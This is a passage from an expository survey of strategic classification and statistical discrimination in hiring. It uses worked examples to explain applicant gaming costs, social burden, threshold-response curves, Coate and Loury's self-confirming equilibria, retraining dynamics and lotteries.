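In one of their examples, rescaled here to 0–100, each point added to a test score costs the low-cost group 3 percent of what the job is worth and the high-cost group 4 percent. Low-cost applicants will therefore raise their scores by up to 33 points, and high-cost applicants by up to 25. Low-cost applicants are qualified if their original score is at least 40. High-cost applicants need only 30, because the test understates their ability even before anyone prepares for it.

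| Threshold | Low-cost applicants get in from | High-cost applicants get in from | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 22 | 30 | Hires unqualified low-cost applicants |
| 64 | 31 | 39 | Makes both mistakes |
| 73 | 40 | 48 | Rejects qualified high-cost applicants |

If the employer set the threshold below 55, she would hire more unqualified people without hiring any additional qualified ones. If she set it above 73, she would reject more qualified people without rejecting any additional unqualified ones. The best threshold is therefore between 55 and 73, however she weighs hiring an unqualified person against rejecting a qualified one. Any unqualified person she hires has low costs, and any qualified person she rejects has high costs. Hu and colleagues prove this for any rising cost function with a single score, and for linear costs with several features.

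The shape of the cost function can determine who bears the employer's mistakes. Suppose the groups are equally large, their costs are proportional, starting scores are evenly spread, and accepting an unqualified applicant is as bad as rejecting a qualified one. The employer then picks the strictest threshold in the range if each point costs more than the last, as in the quadratic form, and the most lenient if each point costs less. With the strictest threshold, her only mistakes are rejecting qualified high-cost applicants.

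Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing the high-cost group can backfire. In their example, each further point costs an applicant less than the last. Without a subsidy, the employer's best threshold is about 40. She then admits every qualified high-cost applicant, along with unqualified low-cost applicants who start between 27 and 40. When she can offer a subsidy, she pays 44 percent of the high-cost group's expenses and raises the threshold to about 55, which keeps out the unqualified low-cost applicants as she intended.

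The subsidised group loses too. Qualified members who start between 30 and 35 now fail. One who starts just above 35 used to spend a little under half of what the job is worth and now spends nearly all of it, even after the subsidy. One who starts at 45 used to get in for free and now spends 46 percent of the job's value. Nobody in either group is better off, and only the employer gains. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen, which doesn't mean it usually will. An employer can avoid it by keeping the old threshold when she introduces the subsidy.

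The result depends on applicants raising their scores without gaining skill. The subsidy in this model pays for points that give the employer no new information about who can do the job. But it also brings the two groups' costs closer together, so she can set a stricter threshold with fewer mistakes, and applicants then spend more for the same outcome. If the subsidy paid for real skill, she would want to hire the people it brought over the threshold, and a reactive employer would tend to lower her threshold as the pool improved. Hu and colleagues add that unequal access to real improvement may be more troubling, because the resulting gap in qualifications then seems justified.

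### What qualified people pay to be recognised

Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the average cost, among people who are already qualified, of getting a passing score. Each person's cost is the lowest that would get them a passing score, which is zero for anyone who already passes. The average includes qualified people who would decide not to incur that cost.

Suppose four qualified applicants score 40, 50, 60 and 70, and each extra point costs $500. With a threshold of 60, the first must spend $10,000, the second $5,000 and the other two nothing, so the average burden is $3,750. Raising the threshold to 70 doubles it to $7,500. In a group with the same scores but twice the cost per point, the average burden rises from $7,500 to $15,000, so the gap between the groups also doubles, from $3,750 to $7,500.

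The gap can also arise when both groups face the same costs. If the qualified members of another group all score 10 points lower, perhaps because they make more grammatical errors in a second language, their burden is $7,500 at the first threshold and $12,500 at the second. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so a higher threshold widened the gap in burden. The researchers assumed the cost of raising a score rather than measuring it.

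They also prove that an employer who makes better decisions by raising her threshold to guard against gaming always increases the burden. The proof assumes that every route to the same chance of being qualified costs the same, so choosing a rule means choosing one threshold. When rules can vary more, accuracy and burden are less closely linked. In experiments on real data, *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) found that equally accurate models could impose very different burdens, and that the most accurate models had consistently low ones.

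Social burden leaves out the cost of becoming qualified. At the engineering firm, the social burden is zero because qualified applicants always pass, but each of them paid $20,000 for the course. An auditor who wants to know what a hiring rule costs people therefore needs both the social burden and the cost of becoming qualified.

Two groups can have equal error rates and still face different costs to pass. A firm might reject a quarter of the qualified applicants in each group, while those rejected in one group need another $1,000 to pass and those in the other need $10,000. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes this point about recourse, the advice that a rejected applicant gets on what to change. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) finds that people usually have to do more to follow advice designed to stay valid when the employer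 updates her model, and that this increase is larger for minority groups.

### Fairness in the cost of responding

Most of this work compares groups, but a fixed threshold also treats near-identical individuals very differently. Suppose the threshold is 60 and applicants find the job worth the effort of raising their score by up to 25 points. Someone who starts at 35 gets the job, but the effort cancels out almost all of its value, while someone who starts at 34.9 makes no effort and doesn't get it. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove that a fixed threshold always creates such a jump under fairly general conditions, and propose choosing the threshold at random.

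If the employer draws the threshold at random, evenly between 55 and 65, and applicants respond to the number drawn, the first person spends 45 percent of the job's value on average and the second 44 percent, and their chances of getting the job are almost equal. Zuo and Khalili show how to find the most accurate way of drawing the threshold that keeps such differences within a chosen limit. However, only the averages are fair, because after the draw one of two similar applicants may still spend a lot while the other gets nothing. An employer may also find it hard to explain to a rejected applicant that last month's threshold was lower. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that applicants who expect similar people to get similar results may copy someone who got in.

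*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) examines how much desirable effort a rule encourages in each group. It extends the quadratic cost to several features, so that the cost of working on one can depend on how much work goes into another. An outside body, such as a regulator, specifies which improvements are desirable, and the employer limits how much the groups' incentives to make them can differ.

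When there is only one skill and the same rule applies to everyone, such a limit can hold both groups back. Suppose each unit of skill earns an applicant 6, and *C* is 2 in one group and 3 in the other. Applicants improve until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so the groups gain 3 units and 2 units. To halve the gap, the employer has to halve the reward, which reduces the gains to 1.5 units and 1 unit and leaves even the high-cost group less skilled than it was under the original reward.

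An employer who scores several skills can put more weight on those that are about equally hard for both groups to acquire, but her scores become less accurate if those skills predict performance less well. Using American census data split by age, country and education, Efthymiou and colleagues found that the limit reduced accuracy most when the groups differed mainly in the features that the outside body wanted people to improve.

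*The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) distinguishes the gap in how much each group's scores rise from the gap in what its members gain after subtracting the cost of the change. If two groups raise their scores by the same amount but one has higher costs, their net gains can still differ.

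## Work out how many applicants invest at each threshold

The return to investing, which the cost tables took as given, depends on where the employer sets the threshold, so each threshold produces its own qualification rate. The response curve shows these rates. An employer needs at least a rough idea of this curve to predict the effect of raising or lowering the threshold.

### From the threshold to the qualification rate

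Call the threshold *s*. Let F_q(s) be the chance that a qualified applicant scores below it, and F_u(s) the same chance for an unqualified applicant. Becoming qualified then raises an applicant's chance of the job by F_u(s) − F_q(s). In Coate and Loury's model, an applicant invests if

cost ≤ *w* × [F_u(s) − F_q(s)]

where *w* is the value of the job. The right-hand side is the return to investing, now as a function of the threshold, and the group's cost distribution turns it into a qualification rate as before.

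The return is zero at both ends of the scale, because everyone gets in at a threshold of 0 and nobody gets in at a threshold above every score. In between, raising the threshold slightly shuts out the applicants who score just above the old one. If unqualified applicants get such scores more often than qualified ones do, the unqualified applicants' chances fall more and the return rises. Once the threshold passes the score that is equally common in both groups, each further rise reduces the qualified applicants' chances more, and the return falls. The return therefore has a single peak. Better pay makes the peak higher, but its position depends only on the test.

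### A running example

The graded score from earlier will serve again. Scores run from 0 to 1, with a density of 2*x* among qualified applicants and 2(1 − *x*) among unqualified ones. That makes F_q(s) equal to *s*² and F_u(s) equal to 2*s* − *s*², so being qualified raises the chance of the job by 2*s*(1 − *s*). If the job is worth 10, the return to investing is

20*s*(1 − *s*)

which reaches its maximum of 5 at a threshold of 0.5. The skill costs 2 for 20 percent of applicants, 4 for another 40 percent and 8 for the remaining 40 percent.

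| Threshold | Return to investing | Qualification rate | Share hired | Qualified share of hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 3.20 | 20% | 70% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 20% | 64% | 29% |
| 0.30 | 4.20 | 60% | 74% | 74% |
| 0.40 | 4.80 | 60% | 65% | 78% |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 60% | 55% | 82% |
| 0.80 | 3.20 | 20% | 10% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% | Under 1% | 0% |

With only three cost levels, the curve rises and falls in steps. Applicants with a cost of 2 train if the threshold is between about 0.11 and 0.89, and those with a cost of 4 train if it is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Applicants with a cost of 8 never train, because the return on training never exceeds 5. Nobody trains at a threshold of 0.05, where nearly everyone gets in anyway, or at 0.95, where hardly anyone does.

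### Why a higher threshold can mean more hires

Between 0.25 and 0.30 the table shows something odd. The employer becomes stricter, and the share of applicants she hires goes up from 64 to 74 percent. The share hired is

[1 − F_u(s)] + qualification rate × [F_u(s) − F_q(s)]

since everyone has at least the unqualified applicant's chance and the qualified have something on top. A higher threshold changes this sum in two ways. The rationing effect is the loss of applicants who would have passed before and now don't. If the qualification rate had stayed at 20 percent, the share hired would have fallen from 64 to 57 percent. The investment effect comes from the change in the pool. The return rises from 3.75 to 4.2, which is enough to persuade the 40 percent of applicants whose cost is 4. At the new threshold each of them passes with a chance of 91 percent instead of 49, and this adds 17 percentage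 points to the share hired.

The investment effect can work against the rationing effect only on the rising side of the curve. Above 0.5, a stricter threshold turns away more applicants and also discourages them from training. Even on the rising side it may be too weak to matter. Coate and Loury show that the share hired falls as the threshold rises there if

*L* / (*L* − 1) > d[*c* *G*(*c*)] / d*c*

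Here *L* is how many times as common the score *s* is among the unqualified as among the qualified, *G*(*c*) is the share of applicants with a cost of *c* or less, and *c* equals the return at *s*. This leads to a rough rule of thumb that rationing does better at every threshold if test scores are a poor guide to who invested, or if the skill would not be worth its cost to the average applicant even at the threshold where the return is highest.

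The second half of that rule fails in the running example, where the average cost is 5.2 and the return never exceeds 5, yet the share hired still jumps. Coate and Loury illustrated the rule with smooth cost distributions, whereas here 40 percent of applicants have the same cost and so change their decisions at the same threshold. If costs were spread evenly between 0 and 10.4, with the same average, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.30 would lower the share hired from 70 to 66 percent. Employers should therefore expect sudden responses mainly where many applicants face similar costs, as they might for a standard course with a fixed fee.

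Pools with different shares of qualified applicants can produce the same hiring rate. The employer hires about 70 percent of applicants at a threshold of 0.20, when a fifth of the pool is qualified, and again at 0.34, when three fifths of it is. This matters when a law requires equal hiring rates for two groups.

### Better pay, better tests and more skill

Raising the value of the job raises the return by the same proportion at every threshold. If the job were worth 20 instead of 10, everyone, including applicants with a cost of 8, would train at thresholds between 0.28 and 0.72.

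How many applicants train depends on how much they expect the job to be worth. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* studies groups that face the same rule but expect different rewards, and notes that American women earned 83 percent of what men earned in 2021. If one group expects the job to be worth 8.3 and the other expects 10, 20 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second will train at a threshold of 0.30. The first group reaches 60 percent only at thresholds between about 0.41 and 0.59. A threshold in the middle of the range therefore helps somewhat, because more of the applicants who expect less will train.

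A more accurate test usually has a similar effect to better pay. Suppose the densities become 3*x*² for the qualified and 3(1 − *x*)² for the unqualified, which separates the two groups more sharply. The return becomes 30*s*(1 − *s*), the same as if the job were worth 15 under the old test. At a threshold of 0.20, the qualification rate rises from 20 to 60 percent, and the employer also makes fewer mistakes.

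This doesn't hold for every test and threshold. Suppose qualified applicants average 60 points, unqualified ones average 40, and luck shifts each score by an amount that follows a bell curve. With a threshold of 50, halving the standard deviation of luck from 20 to 10 points increases the advantage of being qualified from 38 to 68 percentage points. With a threshold of 80, the same change cuts the advantage from about 14 points to 2, because the average qualified applicant needs 20 points of luck to pass, and that much luck is rarer with the better test.

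Accuracy has a different drawback when effort raises an applicant's score without adding skill. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, find that as the test becomes more accurate, the employer first gains and then loses. Once the test is very accurate, hardly any unqualified applicants pass by luck, so the employer gains little more from screening them out. But effort has become a surer way to get the job, so some unqualified applicants who used to make no effort now find it worthwhile, and their chance of being hired rises from almost zero to almost one. In Coate and Loury's model, the same effort would have made these applicants able to do the job, and the employer would benefit from hiring them. The employer in Si and Zhou's model can avoid the loss if she can commit to a high threshold in advance.

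Many skills also come in degrees, and for these the response curve shows how much skill applicants acquire at each threshold. With the lower of the two quadratic costs from earlier, improving by *m* points costs $48*m*²/2. The job is worth an extra $60,000, and luck has a standard deviation of 20 points. An applicant keeps improving until the cost of one more point equals the resulting increase in her chance of getting the job, multiplied by the job's value. She improves by about 21 points if the threshold is 10 points above her starting level, by 25 if it is 25 above, and by only 6 if it is 40 above. The curve still has a hump, but it falls steeply after the peak. If the score were exact, she would pay $38,400 to improve by the full 40 points and be sure of the job. With a noisy score, the same improvement gives her only an even chance, worth $30,000, so she improves very little.

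### When the number of places is fixed

So far the employer has hired everyone who reaches the threshold. But she often has a fixed number of jobs, and then she can't choose the threshold freely. Sahoo and Wager (2022) stress in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* that the threshold then depends on how applicants respond, and applicants respond to the threshold they expect.

In the running example, with 70 places for every 100 applicants, two outcomes are possible. If applicants expect a cut-off of about 0.20, a fifth of them train, and the 70th best score is indeed about 0.20. If they expect about 0.35, three fifths train, and the 70th best score is about 0.35. The employer hires the same number either way but gets a much better workforce in the second case.

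With 30 places, the share of applicants who train may never settle. Suppose 60 percent of this year's applicants have trained, which puts the cut-off at 0.74. If next year's applicants expect the same cut-off, the return on training is 3.9, so those with a cost of 4 don't train. Only 20 percent train, and the cut-off drops to 0.55. The year after, applicants expect this lower cut-off and find training worthwhile again, so the rate goes back to 60 percent. Emelianov and colleagues saw similar cycles in simulations where candidates responded to one another's latest choices. When candidates responded to the whole history of past choices, their effort seemed to settle.

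In *Strategic ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) model applicants who compete only on rank. Applicants start with different levels of skill, and an applicant's score is that skill multiplied by a factor that grows with effort. The school or employer sets the chance of a place at each rank. Liu and colleagues prove that effort doesn't change who gets in. A more skilled applicant can always match a less skilled rival with less effort, so in equilibrium nobody moves to a rank with a better chance. Successful applicants still have to make just enough effort that the best rejected applicant wouldn't gain by overtaking them. The weakest successful applicant's effort therefore cancels out the benefit of the place.

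*Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Cotton, Hickman and Price, 2020) models people who compete on rank by acquiring skill that is useful in itself. In the model, when acquiring skill becomes easier for their rivals, people who acquire it easily invest more to stay ahead, and most others invest less because they can no longer win the better places. A recruitment drive that attracts excellent candidates may therefore leave other applicants less prepared than before.

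### Why a lottery can narrow the gap

When applicants compete on rank, members of a group with fewer resources get fewer places and work harder for those they do get. Liu and colleagues find that some randomness reduces both disadvantages. Suppose two equally large groups have the same spread of skill, but the same skill and effort produce a score 20 percent lower in group B, perhaps because its schools are worse. There are 20 places for every 100 applicants. The employer can hire the top 20 or draw 20 at random from the top 40. The figures below use the effort and cost functions from Liu and colleagues' illustrations and assume that skill is spread evenly.

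| | Hire the top 20 | Draw 20 from the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A hired | 29% | 23% |
| Share of group B hired | 11% | 17% |
| Value a strong A applicant keeps after effort | 69% of the job | 45% of the job |
| Value an equally skilled B applicant keeps | 23% of the job | 38% of the job |
| Average score of those hired | 100 | 63 |

The strong applicants in the table are more skilled than 95 percent of their own group. Both reach the top 20, but the one from group B needs more than twice as much effort to get there. Under the lottery, reaching the top 40 gives only a 50 percent chance of a job, so applicants compete less for a place and group B needs less extra effort. The wider pool also includes more of group B. Drawing names from all 100 applicants would close the gap completely, but nobody would make any effort.

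This leaves the employer with weaker hires, as the last row shows. The average score among all applicants, including those she rejects, rises by about a quarter, because people ranked between 20th and 40th now have a reason to try. That benefits other employers and the applicants, but a single firm has little reason to provide it. Liu and colleagues do find that an employer can gain from a lottery herself if it has three levels of hiring probability instead of two and a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest.

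Research on contests gives another reason why strict ranking may reduce effort. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy, 2018) models competitors who have the same ability and find each extra unit of output harder to produce than the last. Making the ranking more accurate gets everyone to work harder at first, but beyond some point the competition is so intense that people start dropping out, and total output falls. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) shows that a lottery among those above a threshold can keep people from dropping out, but only if performance is measured accurately. When the measurement is very noisy, total effort is highest if the best performers win. Lotteries are usually justified on the opposite grounds, that measurement is inaccurate. The British Academy, for instance, draws lots among grant proposals that meet a quality threshold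 because reviewers can't rank them reliably.

These results favour lotteries because they count everyone's effort as output. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) studies effort that goes into looking better, and finds that a partial lottery is never the best choice in that case. The allocator should either rank people strictly and accept the wasted effort, or remove the incentive to make any effort.

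Applicants may be better off when a selection rule ignores some differences in score. *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions* (Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues, 2025) uses Turkish data to estimate the effect of treating the lowest 63 percent of university entrance test scores as equal and choosing among those applicants by lottery. Applicants would be about 32 percent better off, and none would be worse off before the draw. Some would face worse prospects for a place than their rank now gives them, but the reduction in cramming would more than make up for this. The estimate assumes that cramming teaches students little of lasting use. If an employer's applicants prepare by learning the job, the same lottery would lead them to do less of the training she wants.

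## Find where thresholds and skills settle

The response curve gives the qualification rate at each threshold, but the employer chooses her threshold based on that rate. In the running example, only 20 percent of applicants train when the threshold is 0.25, so the employer will raise it to 0.80. A threshold lasts only if it is the best one for the pool it produces. Coate and Loury showed that several thresholds can meet this condition for the same applicants, so two groups with the same abilities can end up with different thresholds.

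### The employer's best threshold and the applicants' response

In Coate and Loury's model, many identical employers meet workers at random. The workers belong to two groups with the same cost distribution, and they take the same test. As before, an employer hires anyone whose score makes the expected gain cover the expected loss, so the more optimistic she is about a group, the lower her threshold. Applicants respond along the curve from the previous section, and the share who become qualified at a threshold of *s* is

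*G*(*w* × [F_u(s) − F_q(s)])

where *G*(*c*) is again the share of applicants with a cost of *c* or less. An equilibrium is a belief about each group that confirms itself: the best threshold for a belief of π leads exactly π of the group to train.

To complete the running example, suppose the employer gains as much from a good hire as she loses from a bad one. Her best threshold is then 1 − π.

| Employer's belief | Best threshold | Return to investing | Share who train |
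|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 3.20 | 20% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 3.75 | 20% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 4.20 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.40 | 4.80 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 3.20 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0% |

Employers' beliefs about the share of a group that is qualified are self-confirming at 0, 20 and 60 percent. In the model, employers can hold different beliefs about the two groups, so they may correctly expect 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other to be qualified. They then hire about 65 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. A qualified member of the second group has a 36 percent chance of being hired, the same as an unqualified member of the first.

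### Why there can be several equilibria

Coate and Loury's Proposition 1 gives a condition for this to happen. Imagine a graph with the threshold along the bottom and the qualification rate up the side. The applicants' curve is the hump-shaped response curve. The employer's curve slopes down, and its height at each threshold is the belief that would make that threshold her best choice:

π = loss × *u*(*s*) / [loss × *u*(*s*) + gain × *q*(*s*)]

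Here *q*(*s*) and *u*(*s*) are again how common the score *s* is among qualified and unqualified applicants. Equilibria are the points where the curves meet. The proposition assumes that the cost distribution and the likelihood ratio change without jumps, that nobody can train for free, that higher scores are always better evidence of skill, and that any score could come from an unqualified applicant. Under these assumptions, if the applicants' curve is above the employer's at even one threshold, there are at least two equilibria in which some applicants train.

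The employer's curve is higher than the applicants' near a threshold of 0, because almost nobody trains there, yet she would set such a low threshold only if she believed many in the group were qualified. It is also higher near a threshold of 1, where training is hardly ever worthwhile but she would still need to believe that some applicants were qualified. If the applicants' curve is higher somewhere in between, it must cross the employer's once on the way up and once on the way down. The applicants' curve is sure to rise above the employer's if the job is valuable enough to applicants, or if the employer gains enough from a good hire compared with what she loses from a bad one.

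In another equilibrium, the employer hires nobody and nobody trains. The engineering firm was in this position after it decided that only one in five members of a group was qualified.

The running example doesn't meet all the conditions, since its costs come in three lumps and only qualified applicants get scores very close to 1. The lumps give it several equilibria. If costs were spread evenly between 0 and 10.4, with the same average, the only equilibrium with any training would be at 48 percent. Groups with the same costs would then end up at the same rate unless employers began by refusing to hire anyone from one group. An employer therefore needs to know something about applicants' costs before assuming that a poor reputation will perpetuate itself.

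### Which equilibria last

Beliefs are rarely exactly right, so it matters what happens after a small mistake. Coate and Loury assume that employers set their threshold for the previous qualification rate, that applicants respond, and that the process repeats:

next π = *G*(*w* × [F_u(s*) − F_q(s*)]), where *s** is the best threshold for the current π

An equilibrium is stable if beliefs that start close to it return to it. On the graph, this requires the employer's curve to be steeper than the applicants' curve where they cross. A small error in the employer's belief then moves the threshold only a little, and the resulting change in training is smaller than the original error.

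All three equilibria in the running example are stable. An employer who starts out believing that 25 percent of applicants are qualified sets a threshold of 0.75. Only a fifth of applicants train, so she moves to 0.80 and stays there. If she starts at 30 percent, her threshold of 0.70 makes training worthwhile for applicants whose cost is 4. She then finds that 60 percent are qualified and moves to 0.40. The tipping belief between these outcomes is about 28 percent, where the return to training is exactly 4. A second tipping belief is about 11 percent, where the return is exactly 2. Below it nobody trains, and the employer soon stops hiring from the group.

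Too much optimism can also leave a group with few qualified workers. An employer who believes that 80 percent are qualified sets a threshold of 0.20, which makes the job so easy to get that only 20 percent train. She then raises the threshold to 0.80, and the group is stuck at the low rate. If she had instead given her old belief and the new evidence equal weight, she would have believed that 50 percent were qualified and set a threshold of 0.50, and the group would have ended up at 60 percent.

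With evenly spread costs, beliefs change more gradually. An employer who begins by believing that 5 percent are qualified finds 9 percent in the next round, then 16, 26, 37 and 45, and finally about 48.

Coate and Loury also show that applicants and the employer both prefer an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate. Applicants gain because the threshold is lower, which gives each of them a better chance of the job even if their decision about training stays the same. The employer gains because she draws from a better pool. For every 100 applicants in the 20 percent equilibrium, she makes about 7 good hires and 3 bad ones, a net gain of 4. In the 60 percent equilibrium, she makes about 50 good hires and 14 bad ones, a net gain of 36. The low equilibrium is a coordination failure that benefits nobody, and raising one group out of it would not harm the other group.

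### Retraining a hiring model does the same thing

An employer who refits a hiring model to recent applicants every year follows this process, even if nobody at the firm has an opinion about any group. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) describes the process for rules that use many features. In each round, the institution chooses the most profitable rule for the current population, and people then decide whether to become qualified under that rule. An equilibrium is a set of qualification rates that this cycle leaves unchanged. Somerstep and colleagues make the same connection for thresholds, where a policy that retraining no longer changes is an equilibrium of Coate and Loury's model.

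In the running example, a model fitted to a pool in which 20 percent of applicants are qualified will give a threshold of 0.80 every year. Its predictions will be accurate. More data of the same kind won't change the threshold, and careful retraining won't reveal that the same applicants could support one of 0.40.

Retraining may also never settle. Somerstep and colleagues find that it is sure to converge if the job pays little enough and some technical conditions hold, but it may not if the job pays a lot. In the example with evenly spread costs, if the job is worth 17 instead of 10, the process ends up alternating between pools in which about 49 and 82 percent are qualified. The employer sets a threshold of 0.51 after a weak year, which makes many people train, then drops it to 0.18 after the strong year that follows, and many stop. If she averaged her previous estimate with the new one,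 the rate would settle at about 69 percent. Retraining converged in all kinds of market in Somerstep and colleagues' own experiments, so these cycles may be uncommon.

A more accurate test can remove a bad equilibrium. Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that if some rule never makes a mistake, there is only one equilibrium in which anybody trains, and in it everyone whose cost is below the value of the job trains. An imperfect test can also help. With the sharper test from the previous section, a belief of 20 percent leads to a threshold of about 0.67 and a return of 6.7, so 60 percent train and the belief is no longer self-confirming. Almost any starting belief above 1 percent now leads to the 60 percent equilibrium.

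### What an auditor would see

Suppose an auditor checks whether predictions are accurate for the employer who hires 65 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other. He will find that they are. In both groups, applicants who score exactly at the threshold have a 50 percent chance of being qualified, so she isn't turning away better candidates from one group than she accepts from the other.

In this example, 78 percent of hires from the favoured group are qualified, compared with 69 percent from the group that faces the higher threshold. So few members of the second group train that, even at a threshold of 0.80, many of those who pass do so by luck. An auditor who compared how well the two groups' hires perform might therefore wrongly suspect that the employer held the favoured group to a stricter standard.

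The auditor can see the different thresholds if he has everyone's scores, because the employer hires applicants who score between 0.40 and 0.80 if they are in one group and rejects them if they are in the other. If he also knew which rejected applicants were qualified, he would see that she turns away 16 percent of qualified applicants in the favoured group and 64 percent in the other. Firms seldom know this, because they don't observe how the people they reject would have performed.

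These figures don't show why fewer members of the second group are qualified. Coate and Loury warn that observers may attribute the gap to an inherent limitation of the group, even though the groups in their model differ only in how employers treat them. The auditor would need evidence on each group's training costs, or on how skills changed after a threshold changed. If members of both groups face the same costs and expect the same rewards but train at different rates, the threshold is a likely cause.

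### Could employers or contracts break the pattern?

Employers would have a reason to want the better equilibrium, but Coate and Loury argue that competition doesn't bring it about because no single employer can change what applicants do. Workers in their model decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so they respond to the average treatment they expect. If one small employer lowers her threshold from 0.80 to 0.40, she makes about 17 good hires and 29 bad ones per 100 applicants and loses money, while the return to training hardly changes. In the running example, half of all employers would have to lower their thresholds in the same way before applicants with a training cost of 4 found training worthwhile.

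This answer depends on random matching. Without it, a firm known for its low threshold might attract members of the group who trained in order to apply there. Coate and Loury acknowledge that they leave out this self-selection and what happens when employers start with different beliefs. They add that even if competition eventually wears down false stereotypes, government action could speed this up.

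A large employer with its own promotion ladder is in a better position, because its staff know whose rule they face. Coate and Loury accept that such an employer could discover the truth by experimenting with different standards, but the change must be large enough. If the employer lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75, the return rises to 3.75 and nobody else trains, which might persuade it that the group doesn't respond to incentives. At 0.72 the return is just over 4, and the qualified share triples. This larger cut reduces the employer's net gain per 100 applicants only from 4 to about 3.4 before anyone responds. The experiment must also last long enough for people to learn of the new threshold and finish training. An employer convinced that the group has less innate ability probably won't try.

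Another objection concerns pay. Ryoo (1995), in *Statistical Discrimination, Affirmative Action, and Mismatch*, points out that the bad equilibria disappear if workers can post a bond that the firm keeps if they turn out to be unqualified. In the running example, where the job is worth 10, a bond of more than 10 would deter every unqualified applicant. The firm could then hire anyone willing to post it, and everyone would train, because training costs no one more than 8. Ryoo concludes that the market may not support the contracts that Coate and Loury assume.

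Such a bond is hard to arrange. For the engineers, it would have to exceed $60,000, which is more than most people looking for a first job could afford. The firm would also be tempted to declare good workers unqualified and keep their money, and it must be able to measure how well each person did. Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, agree that discrimination would vanish from their model if firms could pay workers for their own contribution to output, but they have in mind firms that can observe only total output. The objection is therefore most convincing for work such as sales, where individual results are easy to measure, and less so for work in teams. Ryoo avoids the problem by assuming that workers are unsure of their own ability, so a better contract can't get them to reveal it.

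Employers' beliefs may also be wrong, whereas in Coate and Loury's model they are always right in equilibrium. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026), in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, cite evidence that users of the website StackExchange misjudge the relative abilities of women and men. Mistaken beliefs need a different remedy from self-confirming ones. If half of a group is productive but firms think only 40 percent is, better information about each worker makes the mistaken belief matter less and raises the group's average pay. Escudé and colleagues caution that it can still widen the pay gap between groups, because it also changes which tasks firms give people. If the belief is self-confirming, telling employers the true qualification rate does nothing, since they already know it.

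Employers' mistaken beliefs can also become accurate. If 60 percent of a group is qualified but employers think only 20 percent is, they set a threshold of 0.80, and in the next round 20 percent of the group trains. An auditor who checks the employers' belief after that will find it accurate, even though the original mistake caused the gap.

### When one group gains from the other's low investment

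In Coate and Loury's model, what happens to one group has no effect on the other, which makes it hard to explain why a favoured group would defend discrimination. Moro and Norman link the groups by letting firms compete on wages and by making production require both a simple task, which anyone can do, and a complex task, which only qualified workers can do.

Firms compete for workers, so each worker earns what the firm expects her to add to output. In the complex task, her wage is the probability that she is qualified, given her score and group, multiplied by the value of one more qualified worker. In the simple task, everyone earns the same. When more members of group W train, skilled work becomes more plentiful, so its value falls and the value of simple work rises. Members of group B then gain less from training. Members of W face the same change in prices, but they also benefit because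 employers consider a W worker with a given score more likely to be qualified. This benefit can outweigh the effect of the price change, and the groups then specialise in different work.

In Moro and Norman's numerical example, the groups are equally large, the test is right two thirds of the time, and training costs are spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.18. A tenth of each group has a negative cost and would train even without a reward. Welfare in the table is the average wage minus the average cost of training.

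| | Equal treatment | Group B under discrimination | Group W under discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who train | 27% | 10% | 55% |
| Wage after a high score | 0.380 | 0.307 | 0.576 |
| Wage after a low score | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Average welfare | 0.320 | 0.309 | 0.416 |

Group W gains 30 percent from discrimination, and group B loses about 3 percent. B's loss is small because its members do the simple task, which pays more here than under equal treatment. It pays more because firms have more qualified people doing the complex task. Everyone in B earns 0.307 whatever their score, so only those who would train even without higher pay do so.

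Equal treatment has only one equilibrium here, so group B hasn't ended up in the wrong one of several. As long as 55 percent of group W trains, B's best response is to stay at 10 percent. B can reach equality only if W also changes, which would make W worse off. Moro and Norman prove that whenever equal treatment has a single equilibrium, the favoured group does better under discrimination. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (2020) describes another market in which discrimination doesn't require several equilibria under equal treatment.

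The favoured group may also need laws to keep its advantage. If group W is small, skilled workers are so scarce that firms will assign members of group B to the complex task even when few of them are likely to be qualified. This gives members of B a reason to train. In the numerical example, complete segregation can't last in a free market if W makes up less than about 21 percent of the population, yet W's members would gain most from segregation when their group is this small. Moro and Norman suggest that this helps explain why a small ruling group might pass laws like those of apartheid.

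Discrimination can raise total output. In the example, average welfare across both groups is about 0.36 under discrimination and 0.32 under equal treatment, partly because group membership helps firms put people in the right job. Coate and Loury's conclusion that everybody gains when a group moves to a better equilibrium therefore depends on keeping the groups separate.

### When firms have to invest too

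A lower threshold won't attract people who expect to be miserable in the job. *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2017) adds this concern to Coate and Loury's model by letting firms pay to make the workplace suitable for a group, for example with flexible hours. Workers get only a noisy signal of whether a firm has done this, as firms do of whether a worker has trained. Workers then decide whether to apply, and firms decide whom to hire.

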